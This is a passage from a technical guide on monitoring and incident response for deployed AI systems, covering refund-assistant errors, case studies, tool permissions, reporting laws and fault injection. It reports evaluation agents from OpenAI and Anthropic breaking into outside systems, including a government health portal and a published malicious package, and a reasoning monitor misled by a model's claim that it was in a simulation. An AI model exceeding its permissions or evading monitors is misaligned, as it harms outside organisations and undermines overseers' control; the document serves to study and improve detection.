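Feedback can even push the shop in the wrong direction. Suppose that in one month the assistant wrongly grants 80 refunds and wrongly refuses 20. Ten of the customers who were wrongly refused complain, but only one of the 80 who were wrongly given refunds reports the mistake. Because ten of the 11 complaints are about refusals, the shop may instruct the assistant to be more generous, although 80 of its 100 mistakes were refunds it should have refused.

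The shop could ask every customer more questions, but few would answer, and Rao and colleagues list the burden monitoring places on users among the field's open questions. The shop would do better to have staff check a small random sample of conversations against the order system and the current policy, whether or not anyone had complained.

### Air Canada, a sepsis model and clinics in Nairobi

One well-known wrong answer from a chatbot came to light because it cost a customer money. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about the airline's reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the trip. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused to pay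 the difference.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's actions and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument.

A program that compared the chatbot's answers with the pages they linked to might have caught the contradiction, because the missing fact was on Air Canada's own website. Instead, the evidence came from a screenshot Moffatt had kept, and the tribunal ruled about 15 months after the chatbot gave its answer. A customer who believed the chatbot but never claimed the money would have left no sign of a problem. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the case is not evidence about language models in particular.

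Hospitals have better records of what happened afterwards. Epic, an American maker of patient-record software, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The patient developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

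A common measure of such a model is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent, but Wong and colleagues found 63 per cent. At the alarm threshold they studied, the model flagged 18 per cent of hospital stays and still missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12 per cent of its alarms were for patients with sepsis.

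Checks for errors or delays would not have revealed this failure, because the model produced a score for every patient as intended. To find it, the researchers needed the patients' later diagnoses, and even those depend on how doctors define sepsis. The study covered only one hospital system. Epic objected that hospitals need to adjust the model before they use it, but a hospital can adjust it properly only by comparing the scores with its own patients' outcomes, as Wong and colleagues did.

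Outcomes become harder to interpret once people act on a model's output. If a nurse responds to an alarm by giving antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, a simple comparison of alarms with outcomes will count the alarm as false. Rao and colleagues list such feedback loops between people and AI as difficult to monitor.

A comparison group helps detect failures that depend on the context of use. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied a language model that checked clinicians' notes during visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi and warned of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits by clinicians with or without the tool. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

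OpenAI ran the study with Penda Health, the company that owns the clinics, so both had an interest in a good result. The reviewers worked from written notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the measured improvement could be in the notes rather than the care. Even so, the study measured something OpenAI could not have learned from its own telemetry, because the clinics had to provide the notes and doctors had to judge what each clinician should have done.

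### Comparing tool calls with written permissions

A tool call leaves a precise record, so the developer may not have to wait for an outcome to detect that an agent has done something wrong. The kettle trace can show the refund's amount and confirmation, but not whether the assistant was allowed to make the payment, because the shop's key for the payment system works for refunds of any size.

To judge the action, the shop needs a written permission that a program can read. For the refund tool, it might look like this:

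```
agent:       support-assistant
tool:        refund
conditions:  the order belongs to this customer
             delivery was no more than 30 days ago
             total refunds on the order are no more than £25,
             or a member of staff has approved the payment
valid from:  10 January
approved by: head of customer service
```

The kettle refund breaks two of these conditions. It came 42 days after delivery, and the £45 had no approval on record. The refund tool can check both conditions in the shop's order system before it pays. The platform operator could not check them from the tool call alone, because the call contains the order number and amount but no delivery date or approval.

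The limit has to apply to the total for each order. If it applied to each payment, the assistant could refund a £100 set of pans in five payments of £20. The tool should also check for the approval in the shop's staff system, because a customer can type that a manager has agreed to the refund, and the model may pass this on as fact.

Before enforcing a new permission, the shop can test it on old records. Suppose that 90 of its last 600 refunds break the written conditions. Staff review the 90 and find that 20 were mistakes and 70 were for broken goods, which the shop has always accepted for longer than 30 days. The written permission left out this exception, so if the shop had enforced it at once, the tool would have refused 70 customers who deserved their money.

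Refused tool calls are worth recording too. One refusal may mean only that the assistant misread the date. If the assistant then tries a smaller amount, a different order number and a different tool, someone should look at the conversation while it is still going on.

### The laboratories' own agents in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems during internal tests. The laboratories had set the tasks and could search the complete transcripts, so they had far more information than a platform operator normally has about a customer's agent. They still took weeks or months to find most of the break-ins.

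| Incident | Event | Laboratory's discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the Australian government |
| Three breaches by Anthropic's models | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| A fourth breach by an Anthropic model | January | August | Date not published | September |

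OpenAI's agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States), it then gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public material. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the non-public material included aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

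OpenAI notified the Australian agency 84 days after the event. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first 54 days of that delay, when OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It found out through a review of what Information Age describes as billions of evaluation and training runs. It attributed the remaining 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts".

The agency that ran the portal had not noticed the intrusion either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also look into why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government published 18 recommendations on 10 November but did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post that cites the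 Guardian. There is therefore still no official public explanation of what the agency's monitoring missed.

A written permission could have made the agent's conduct easier to detect. If OpenAI had allowed it to read public pages but required it to stop when a site refused access, a program could have flagged any run in which the agent kept trying to get the same data after a refusal. This rule would be too broad by itself. If one run in 1,000 triggered it, mostly by harmlessly reloading a page, a billion runs would produce a million alarms. Reviewers could start with runs in which the agent also created a file on someone else's server, since permission to read a page never includes that. The agent in the Medicare portal had created a small test file, according to OpenAI's email to the agency.

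OpenAI has since changed its monitoring. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this had allowed OpenAI to notify New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). That is much faster than 84 days, but it is one case, and the evidence comes from the company.

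Anthropic began looking for similar cases after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before one of OpenAI's internal monitoring tools raised an alert, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

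Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. The models were instructed to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. They were also told that they had no internet access, which was false because of a mistake in the set-up. Two of the organisations had not detected the activity before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

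Anthropic later found a group of transcripts that the first review had missed, and one of them contained a fourth breach, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A program first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents, which comprised seven runs, and nothing else as serious. Fewer than one in a million of the flagged transcripts therefore contained a breach of this severity, so the program's search was useful only because a model could read the transcripts it flagged.

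Anthropic also revised its explanation of the breaches. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. The later assessment found that the models had often misread or ignored evidence that they were not in one, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote.

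The same problem affects monitoring. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run. The monitor caught two of the three original incidents but missed the most worrying one, in which Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Another set of classifiers, which block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code, would also have stopped two of the three. Anthropic says its new live monitors catch such behaviour reliably, but it tested them on incidents it already knew about.

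An agent's explanation is a poor substitute for written permission. None of Anthropic's prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional one. When researchers reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clear list of permitted targets might have prevented this breach, and would have given a monitor something to compare the model's actions with.

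In Anthropic's four cases, an alarm for any internet connection would have been enough, because there should have been no connections, but this would not work for an agent that needs the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions online. To detect those, a monitor would need information on which sites and actions the institute had allowed.

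A customer's agent might have been blocked earlier than these, because the laboratories had switched off or reduced some of the safeguards that come with their public models. But failures in a customer's agent are also harder to detect, because the operator does not write the customer's instructions, may not be allowed to store the transcript, and often has no record of what the customer's tools did.

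### The facts an application should send back

The operator does not need the shop's whole policy file to learn from its mistakes. A short report on each confirmed mistake would be enough for most purposes:

| Fact | Example | Why the operator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Response identifier | r-504 | To find the model version and server pool |
| Result | Reversed | To distinguish a confirmed mistake from a complaint |
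| Cause | Outdated document | To separate the shop's mistakes from faults in the model service |
| Permission | Exceeded | To find agents that act beyond their permissions |
| Date of discovery | 27 June | To allow for late labels |
| How staff found it | Random check | To allow for biased feedback |

The shop should also send a weekly count of the replies it checked at random, because complaints alone show almost nothing about the error rate. Twelve mistakes in 200 random checks, for example, would mean a rate of about 6 per cent.

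The cause is the most useful field for the operator. Suppose the platform normally receives five reports a day with the cause "wrong number", and the 20 scattered complaints a day from the earlier example raise this to 25. The increase is about nine times the usual chance variation. Even if only a quarter of companies sent reports, the increase would be about 4.5 times the chance variation, and engineers could use the response identifiers to check whether the replies came from the same machines. A report with the cause "outdated document" is for the shop to handle.

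Many companies will not want to send even this much. Rao and colleagues found that a lack of information sharing, including about incidents, hampers every kind of monitoring. A hospital may fear that a patient's lawyer will ask for its list of confirmed mistakes. A law firm may not want anyone to know how often its lawyers correct the assistant. Some operators also sell their own applications, so a customer's error reports could help a competitor. The report contains no text, but its response identifier links it to the conversation if the operator has stored it.

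This objection still applies to Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the subject of Kovacs's *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (2026). The system can search for signs of misuse, but it will treat a £45 refund as normal unless the shop also supplies the £25 limit.

The objection is a good reason to keep the permissions, documents and conversations inside the application, where the developer can compare them and send only the result. It applies less to a short code such as "outdated document". A hospital or law firm that still considers the codes too revealing could send weekly totals for each cause and keep the response identifiers. The operator would then see that "wrong number" reports had risen, but would have to ask for some of the identifiers to find the faulty machines.

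## Responding to an incident

When customers report mistakes, a platform operator still has to decide whether the reports amount to an incident and how to respond. It often has to act before anyone knows the cause. It also needs help from the model developer and the application developers, because each controls something the others don't.

### What each party does

| Step | Platform operator | Model developer | Application developer |
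|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the signal | Compares versions, server pools and reports from other customers | Tries to reproduce the fault on the same version | Checks the output against its own rules and records |
| Preserve records | Stops automatic deletion; saves settings and filter results | Keeps the weights and test results of the affected version | Saves conversations, documents, tool results and stored memory |
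| Judge severity | Counts affected requests and customers | Works out what else the fault could cause | Estimates the harm to users and the money lost |
| Name a person in charge | Appoints an incident lead who can order a rollback | Names someone who can withdraw a version | Names someone who can switch off a tool |
| Contain | Rolls back, reroutes, filters or suspends | Withdraws the version and warns other platforms | Disables the tool or requires staff approval |
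| Tell customers | Tells application developers what is wrong and since when | Tells platform operators and, where the law requires it, the authorities | Tells users and corrects what the application told them |
| Repair | Fixes the serving software, routing or filter | Retrains or adjusts the model | Corrects payments, messages, memory and documents |
| Verify | Tests every server pool and watches live traffic | Reruns the saved cases and its general tests | Reruns its own cases through the whole application |
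| Review | Adds the missing alarm | Adds the failed cases to its release tests | Adds the missing check or permission |

The steps overlap. For example, a shop can switch off its refund tool while the operator is still counting the customers affected.

### Confirming the signal and preserving records

Investigators need a method for following up on an alarm. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a playbook for investigating activity in Microsoft 365 Copilot and its Azure AI services. TechInformed gives the title as *See What Happened*. Investigators first establish who used the AI system, when, and through which service. They then find out what data the system accessed and whether that was normal for the user. They assess the alarm itself only after these steps. It might be for a suspected prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read.

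This order makes it harder to mistake a coincidence for an attack. But the method relies mainly on data about each interaction, such as identity, time and files, so it is better for investigating access than for checking whether an answer was right.

Responders should save the original outputs, because running the same prompt again may produce a different reply. If a fault swapped digits in 1 reply in 10,000, an engineer who reran an affected request 1,000 times would have less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing the fault again.

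Published guidance differs on whether to save evidence before stopping the harm. Microsoft's account of its own incident response process puts containment first, with the investigation running alongside it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends making forensic copies before containment, including copies of model weights and of the database that the application searches. The order usually matters little, because most containment measures destroy little evidence. A rollback leaves the logs intact, and an engineer can stop their automatic deletion in minutes. But responders who plan to erase an agent's memory should copy it first, and they can switch off the agent's tools while they do.

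Privacy rules can also conflict with incident investigations. Microsoft acknowledges that minimal logging and short retention leave investigators with less evidence, and advises organisations to decide before an incident how to balance privacy against the need for evidence.

### Judging severity and putting someone in charge

Severity depends on how many people a fault affects and what it does to them. Microsoft's guidance on AI incidents gives the example of a model that produces inaccurate medical advice, which is a very different risk from one that gets trivia wrong. The operator may not know which affected requests concern medicine, so it could ask customers in advance to mark applications that handle money, health or safety.

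NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) suggests ranking incidents by factors such as the importance of the affected system, the effect on data and how easily the organisation can recover, and warns against handling them in the order they arrive. By that standard, a fault that causes 20 wrong payments an hour should be handled before one that produces 1,000 badly formatted replies.

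One person then needs the authority to act. Microsoft calls this person the incident commander, who combines advice from specialists and need not be the best engineer. The Coalition for Secure AI makes the commander accountable for declaring an incident and taking a model offline, while engineers do the technical work and lawyers advise. The commander needs a deputy with the same powers to cover faults that happen at night.

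### Ways to contain the harm

The speeds in this table are rough estimates for a platform that has prepared each measure in advance.

| Measure | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to the old version | Minutes to a day | Every application on the new version | Also removes improvements and security fixes |
| Rerouting to other machines | Minutes | Requests that would have gone to the faulty machines | Slower replies; data may go to a region the customer's contract forbids |
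| Stricter filter | Minutes to hours | Every request or reply that matches | Blocks harmless text and misses harm that looks normal |
| Switching off a tool | Minutes | One application | Staff have to do the work; the model may still promise the action |
| Suspending an account | Minutes | One customer and all its users | Honest users lose the service; an offender may open another account |
| Withdrawing a model | Hours on one platform, longer across several | Everyone who uses the model | Applications that depend on it stop working; downloaded copies remain |

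The right response depends on the type of failure. A stricter filter might stop fake bank messages but not wrong refunds, which involve no harmful text. Suspending a shop's account because one visitor misused its chat would punish the shop and its other customers. Rerouting requests helps only if some machines are healthy, as some were during Anthropic's 2025 routing fault. Rollback worked for OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update but took about a day.

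The response also depends on the application's design. For an assistant that remembers past conversations, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends isolating the session and resetting the memory. For an assistant that searches documents, the coalition suggests quarantining the suspect source. For an agent, it suggests disabling the agent's tools and checking its permissions.

Microsoft divides its incident response into three stages. In the first hour, staff reduce active harm by blocking known bad inputs, adding filters or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for related cases, sometimes thousands of them, and extend the protection with automated tools. They then fix the problem at its source, for example by updating a classifier or adjusting a model. Microsoft warns that lists of blocked inputs are useful in an emergency but fail as a permanent solution, because attackers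 change their wording.

NIST advises setting an expected duration for each measure. An emergency workaround might last hours, and a temporary one might last two weeks. Without an end date, staff may forget why a restriction exists. They can also make the opposite mistake and remove a workaround that is still needed, as Anthropic did when it removed an old one that had been hiding a compiler bug.

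### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback changes which model answers the next request, but it does not undo actions that other systems have already carried out, such as sending an email, paying out a shop's money or deleting a file, because the platform does not control those systems.

Rolling back to the old version may not stop every new mistake. If the faulty version has told a kitchenware shop's customer that her refund is approved, the old version will read that promise when the application resends the conversation, and may issue the refund. The shop should therefore restart open conversations or pass them to staff.

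Stored memory can preserve a mistake even after a rollback to an earlier model version. Suppose the assistant saves a note that a customer "may return goods at any time". When she comes back a month later, the restored version will read the note and may treat it as shop policy. Someone has to find and delete such notes, which is possible only if each one records when the assistant wrote it and with which model version.

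Faulty conversations can also enter the training data for a later model. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that developers track which user inputs they include in training, so that they can remove the affected ones.

### Telling customers and checking the repair

Early notices will be incomplete. Microsoft recommends that operators separate what they know, what they suspect and what they are doing. For a refund fault, the operator might tell customers that it has confirmed three reports, suspects that morning's release and has begun a rollback. It should also give the fault's start time and the model version, and suggest something customers can do at once, such as requiring staff approval for refunds. A notice that reports only "degraded performance" would give a shop no reason to check its payments.

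One successful test after a repair is weak evidence that the fault is gone. If a fault still affects 1 per cent of replies, a single test will miss it 99 per cent of the time. With 300 independent tests, the chance of missing it every time falls to about 5 per cent. Microsoft therefore follows each stage of its response with a watch period, during which it repeats tests under varied conditions.

Long incidents also wear people out. Staff who handle abuse cases may have to look at violent or exploitative material for days. Microsoft recommends scheduled breaks and structured handovers, partly because exhausted people make worse decisions.

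The Coalition for Secure AI suggests holding a review within one or two weeks of resolving the incident and giving every follow-up action an owner and a deadline. NIST argues that organisations should often share lessons as soon as they learn them, since recovery can now take weeks or months. A platform can sensibly do both, such as by warning customers about a dangerous tool setting right away and holding a full review later.

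### Wrong refunds at 40 shops

In this invented example, 40 shops of about the same size use the same model with a refund tool. Each shop normally pays about two refunds an hour. At 9 a.m., the operator points the name "model-a" to a new version, which had triggered no alarms during a one-day canary release.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The new version begins to answer all requests for "model-a". |
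| 10:00 | The kitchenware shop's hourly count shows nine refunds. The head of customer service reads five of the conversations and finds three refunds for goods delivered more than 30 days ago. |
| 10:15 | She saves the conversations, makes staff approval compulsory for all refunds and sends the operator the response identifiers. |
| 10:40 | Two other shops report the same problem. The operator's duty engineer declares an incident and stops the deletion of logs, and an incident lead takes charge. |
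| 11:00 | All the reported replies came from the new version. But the three shops also use the same sales software, which had an update overnight. The lead orders a rollback without waiting to find out which is to blame. |
| 11:10 | The operator warns all 40 shops and advises them to require staff approval for refunds. |
| 12:00 | The rollback is complete. |
| 13:00 | Refunds requested by the assistants are back to about two an hour at each shop. The operator keeps watching. |
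| 14:00 | With the shops' permission, the model developer tests both versions on 200 saved requests that should have been refused. The old version pays 6 and the new one 140. |
| 17:00 | The operator sends each shop the response identifiers of every reply from the new version. |

The test shows that the new version often skipped the order lookup and relied on what customers said about delivery dates. The developer traces this to training that rewarded the model for finishing tasks in fewer steps.

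If the kitchenware shop was the only one to act before noon, the shops made about 830 wrong refunds in three hours, worth about £33,000 at £40 each. Each shop now has to compare its refunds with its delivery records and decide whether to ask for the money back. Some may prefer to accept the loss, especially since the Air Canada case showed that a company can be liable for what its chatbot tells a customer.

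The review finds that the canary data contained evidence of the problem. The canary handled 1 per cent of the shops' 20,000 daily conversations, and those 200 conversations would normally lead to about eight refunds. They led to 36, but nobody had counted tool calls by name. The operator adds that count to its canary checks, the developer adds the 200 saved requests to its release tests, and the kitchenware shop finally builds the 30-day limit into its refund tool.

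### The cost of a false alarm and the cost of delay

At 11:00, the incident lead thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the new version is to blame. If it is, the operator will have to roll back anyway, so waiting only adds to the losses. If it isn't, the rollback is a wasted effort. The lead should act when the expected loss from waiting is greater than the expected cost of acting needlessly:

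$$p\,L\,t > (1-p)\,C \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{C + L\,t}$$

Here *p* is the chance that the measure would stop the harm, *L* is the loss per hour, *t* is the number of hours until the cause is known, and *C* is the loss from acting needlessly.

The 40 shops are each paying about seven wrong refunds an hour, so *L* is £11,200 an hour. Finding the cause will take another three hours. If an unnecessary rollback costs £6,000 in staff time and disruption to customers, the threshold is 6,000 / (6,000 + 33,600), or about 15 per cent. The lead is right to act at 50 per cent, and would still have been right if the sales software had turned out to be the cause.

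The kitchenware shop can act on even weaker evidence. Staff would spend about 45 minutes of each hour approving nine refunds. At £16 an hour, that costs £36 over three hours, compared with a possible loss of £840. The shop should therefore require approval if the chance that something is wrong is more than about 4 per cent.

A full rollback is harder to justify when it costs more. Suppose the new version also fixes a serious security problem, and bringing that problem back would do £100,000 of damage. The threshold rises to about 75 per cent, so the lead should look for a narrower measure. For example, the operator could send the 40 shops' requests to the old version and leave everyone else on the new one.

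Microsoft believes that unnecessary escalation does little harm, while late escalation can do a great deal. This is usually true of waking an engineer, but less so of a rollback. If an operator always rolled back at a probability of exactly 15 per cent, nearly six in seven rollbacks would be unnecessary, and customers would soon stop trusting its releases. The operator should therefore make it easy to report a concern but set a higher threshold for actions that affect everyone. When people's lives are at risk, *L* is so large that even a small probability justifies acting.

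### Published playbooks and frameworks

Microsoft practises its 13 incident playbooks through readiness drills and tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary incident.

Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, but only about 5 or 6 per cent of these reports led to full AI safety or security cases. In Microsoft's breakdown of cases by impact, 28 per cent were "not a vulnerability", 7.4 per cent were "not a safety harm", and staff could not reproduce another 4.5 per cent. The number of submissions is therefore a better measure of the centre's workload than of how often Microsoft's AI fails.

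NIST's guidance, Special Publication 800-61, revision 3, is for organisations of all kinds. The framework from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, builds on it. OASIS Open announced the framework's release on 18 November 2025 in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025).

| | NIST SP 800-61, revision 3 | Coalition for Secure AI |
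|---|---|---|
| Scope | Cybersecurity incidents | Mainly attacks on AI systems and misuse, but also drift, bias and harmful outputs |
| Structure | Six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover | Five phases, from preparation to review, with a mapping to NIST's functions |
| Command | Organisations should consider naming a lead for each incident | The incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline |
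| Containment | General criteria, such as the type of incident and how long a measure will last | Specific measures for memory, document search and agents |
| Division of work | Contracts should define each party's duties and authority | Providers secure models and infrastructure; application developers and other users detect incidents |
| Procedures | Leaves technical details to other resources | Includes sample playbooks in a format that software can read |

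The difference in scope matters for the refund incident. NIST defines a cybersecurity incident as something that threatens information or systems "without lawful authority", or that breaks the law or security and usage policies. A fake bank message clearly fits, because it breaks the platform's usage rules. The wrong refunds fit poorly, because nobody attacked anything and the operator released the new version itself. An operator that used only NIST's definition could leave its incident team waiting for evidence of an attack before responding to the refunds.

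The Coalition's broader list includes unexpected outputs and agents that take unexpected actions. In its sample playbook for prompt injection, the response depends on the source of the malicious instruction. If it came from a user, the playbook suspends the session. If it came from a document, the playbook filters or re-ranks the search results. If it came from an agent's configuration, the playbook takes the agent offline. In each case, the playbook then alerts the security team.

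The Coalition's division of work is too simple for a shared platform. It groups model developers with the companies that host their models, although only the host may know which server pool produced a reply. It also makes application developers responsible for detecting incidents. That works when an application quotes an outdated returns policy, but not when a routing fault affects only a few requests at each of many companies.

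Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) has proposed a framework that extends existing incident response to AI. It mentions losses from automated transactions by AI agents, which would include the refunds. A platform operator can reasonably use NIST's guidance to organise its incident response in general and the Coalition's guidance for attacks, but it has to write its own playbook for a bad release.

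### Who must report to the authorities

The main AI laws require the companies that develop models or high-risk AI systems to report incidents. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The table shows the reporting rules as of December 2026.

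| Rules | Who reports | What | To whom and how fast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (Article 73) | Provider of the system | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authority, within 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | High-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
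| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Provider of the model | Serious incidents and possible remedies | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, "without undue delay" | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Providers that have signed its safety and security chapter | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary; published in July 2025 |
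| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes injury | State Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | A state office, within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

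SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's category of models with systemic risk also covers only the most capable general-purpose models, so many smaller models fall outside both laws.

These deadlines generally run from when a company learns of the incident or establishes that it happened. If a company took 54 days to discover what its agent did, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, its 15 days to report would start only after that. The laws therefore do more to speed up reporting than detection.

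A platform operator that only hosts other companies' models usually falls outside all five sets of rules. For Claude on Amazon Bedrock, for example, Anthropic has the model developer's duties, although AWS holds many of the records. But under the EU AI Act, an operator can become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying one. Operators that also train powerful models have a developer's duties for those models.

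The wrong refunds would probably not be reportable under any of these rules. A support assistant for a shop is not normally a high-risk system, nobody was hurt, and losses of £33,000 across 40 shops are unlikely to count as serious harm to property. The shops would learn of the fault from the operator only if their contracts required a notice or the operator chose to send one.

Older laws may also apply. The Coalition for Secure AI's chapter on regulators covers data protection, financial and critical infrastructure laws, but none of the AI laws in the table. If a model swaps digits in an order number and shows a customer someone else's address, that may be a personal data breach. Under EU and UK data protection law, the shop would have to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless it was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. A platform operator that processes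 the data for the shop would have to tell the shop about the breach without undue delay.

The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity also requires cloud providers to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A long outage could qualify, but a fall in the quality of a model's answers would be much harder to classify as a significant incident if every server stayed up and no data leaked.

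## Estimating what the monitoring misses

Nobody is required to report an incident that everyone has missed, and it doesn't appear on the operator's dashboard. A month without alarms may mean that nothing went wrong, that the monitoring missed a fault, or that the records stopped arriving.

Doctors have the same problem when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. For a platform operator, the most important number is the share of faults that its monitoring finds. Suppose that a serious fault is present in a share *b* of weeks, that the monitoring finds a share *s* of these faults, and that there are no false alarms. The chance that a quiet week contains a fault is

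$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{quiet}) = \frac{b\,(1-s)}{b\,(1-s) + (1-b)}$$

If faults occur in 20 per cent of weeks and the monitoring detects 30 per cent of them, a quiet week has a 15 per cent chance of containing one. If it detects 95 per cent, the chance is about 1 per cent. The dashboard looks the same in both cases, so the operator has to measure *s*, the share of faults detected, in some other way.

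### Planting known faults

One way to estimate what monitoring misses is to cause faults deliberately, which engineers call fault injection, and count how many the monitoring finds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication between AI agents, explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system.

| Planted fault | How to plant it | What should raise the alarm |
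|---|---|---|
| Wrong model version | Answer some of the operator's own test requests with an older version under the current name | The version check or the quality tests |
| Missing document | Remove the returns policy from a copy of the shop's search index | A count of searches that find nothing |
| Shortened context | Delete the oldest half of each test conversation before the model reads it | Input token counts that fail to grow from call to call |
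| Rule-breaking test account | Open an account that asks for fake bank messages | The classifiers, followed by a reviewer |

Operators can also plant the silent failures described in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025), such as an agent picking an irrelevant tool, getting stuck in a loop or leaving out something the user asked for.

It is safest to plant faults first in a separate copy of the system, because even a small fault can have large effects. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, planted a one-second delay in ChatDev, a system in which several AI agents write software together. Across 30 tasks, each run five times, the delay lengthened runs by about 48 seconds on average. The median increase was only about 14 seconds, so a few very slow runs probably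 account for much of the average.

A copy of the service may have no engineer on duty to respond, so after testing there, the operator should repeat the harmless tests on the live service. The operator can use its own test requests, or a small share of real traffic if the fault cannot hurt anyone. The staff on duty should not know when the test will happen, but someone with the authority to stop it must know.

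Seyedghorban and colleagues built a tool that marks every planted fault in the OpenTelemetry trace. These marks help engineers clean up afterwards, but the operator has to hide them from the monitoring during the test.

The operator should record the share of planted faults found, the time taken to find them and the number of false alarms in similar runs without a fault. It should also record whether each fault left a signal in the logs, triggered an alarm and reached a person. *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (2026) measures the share of planted faults that leave a signal, but a signal doesn't always trigger an alarm, and some alarms never reach a person. Suppose the operator plants 30 faults by removing documents. Of these, 24 leave a signal, 12 trigger an alarm and nine reach an engineer within an hour, so the monitoring has found 30 per cent of the faults.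 The biggest loss is between the signal and the alarm, so better alarm rules would help more than extra records.

### What a perfect score proves

Even if the monitoring finds all 30 planted faults, it may still miss some later. If it misses each fault with probability *m*, the chance that it finds all *n* is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

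$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

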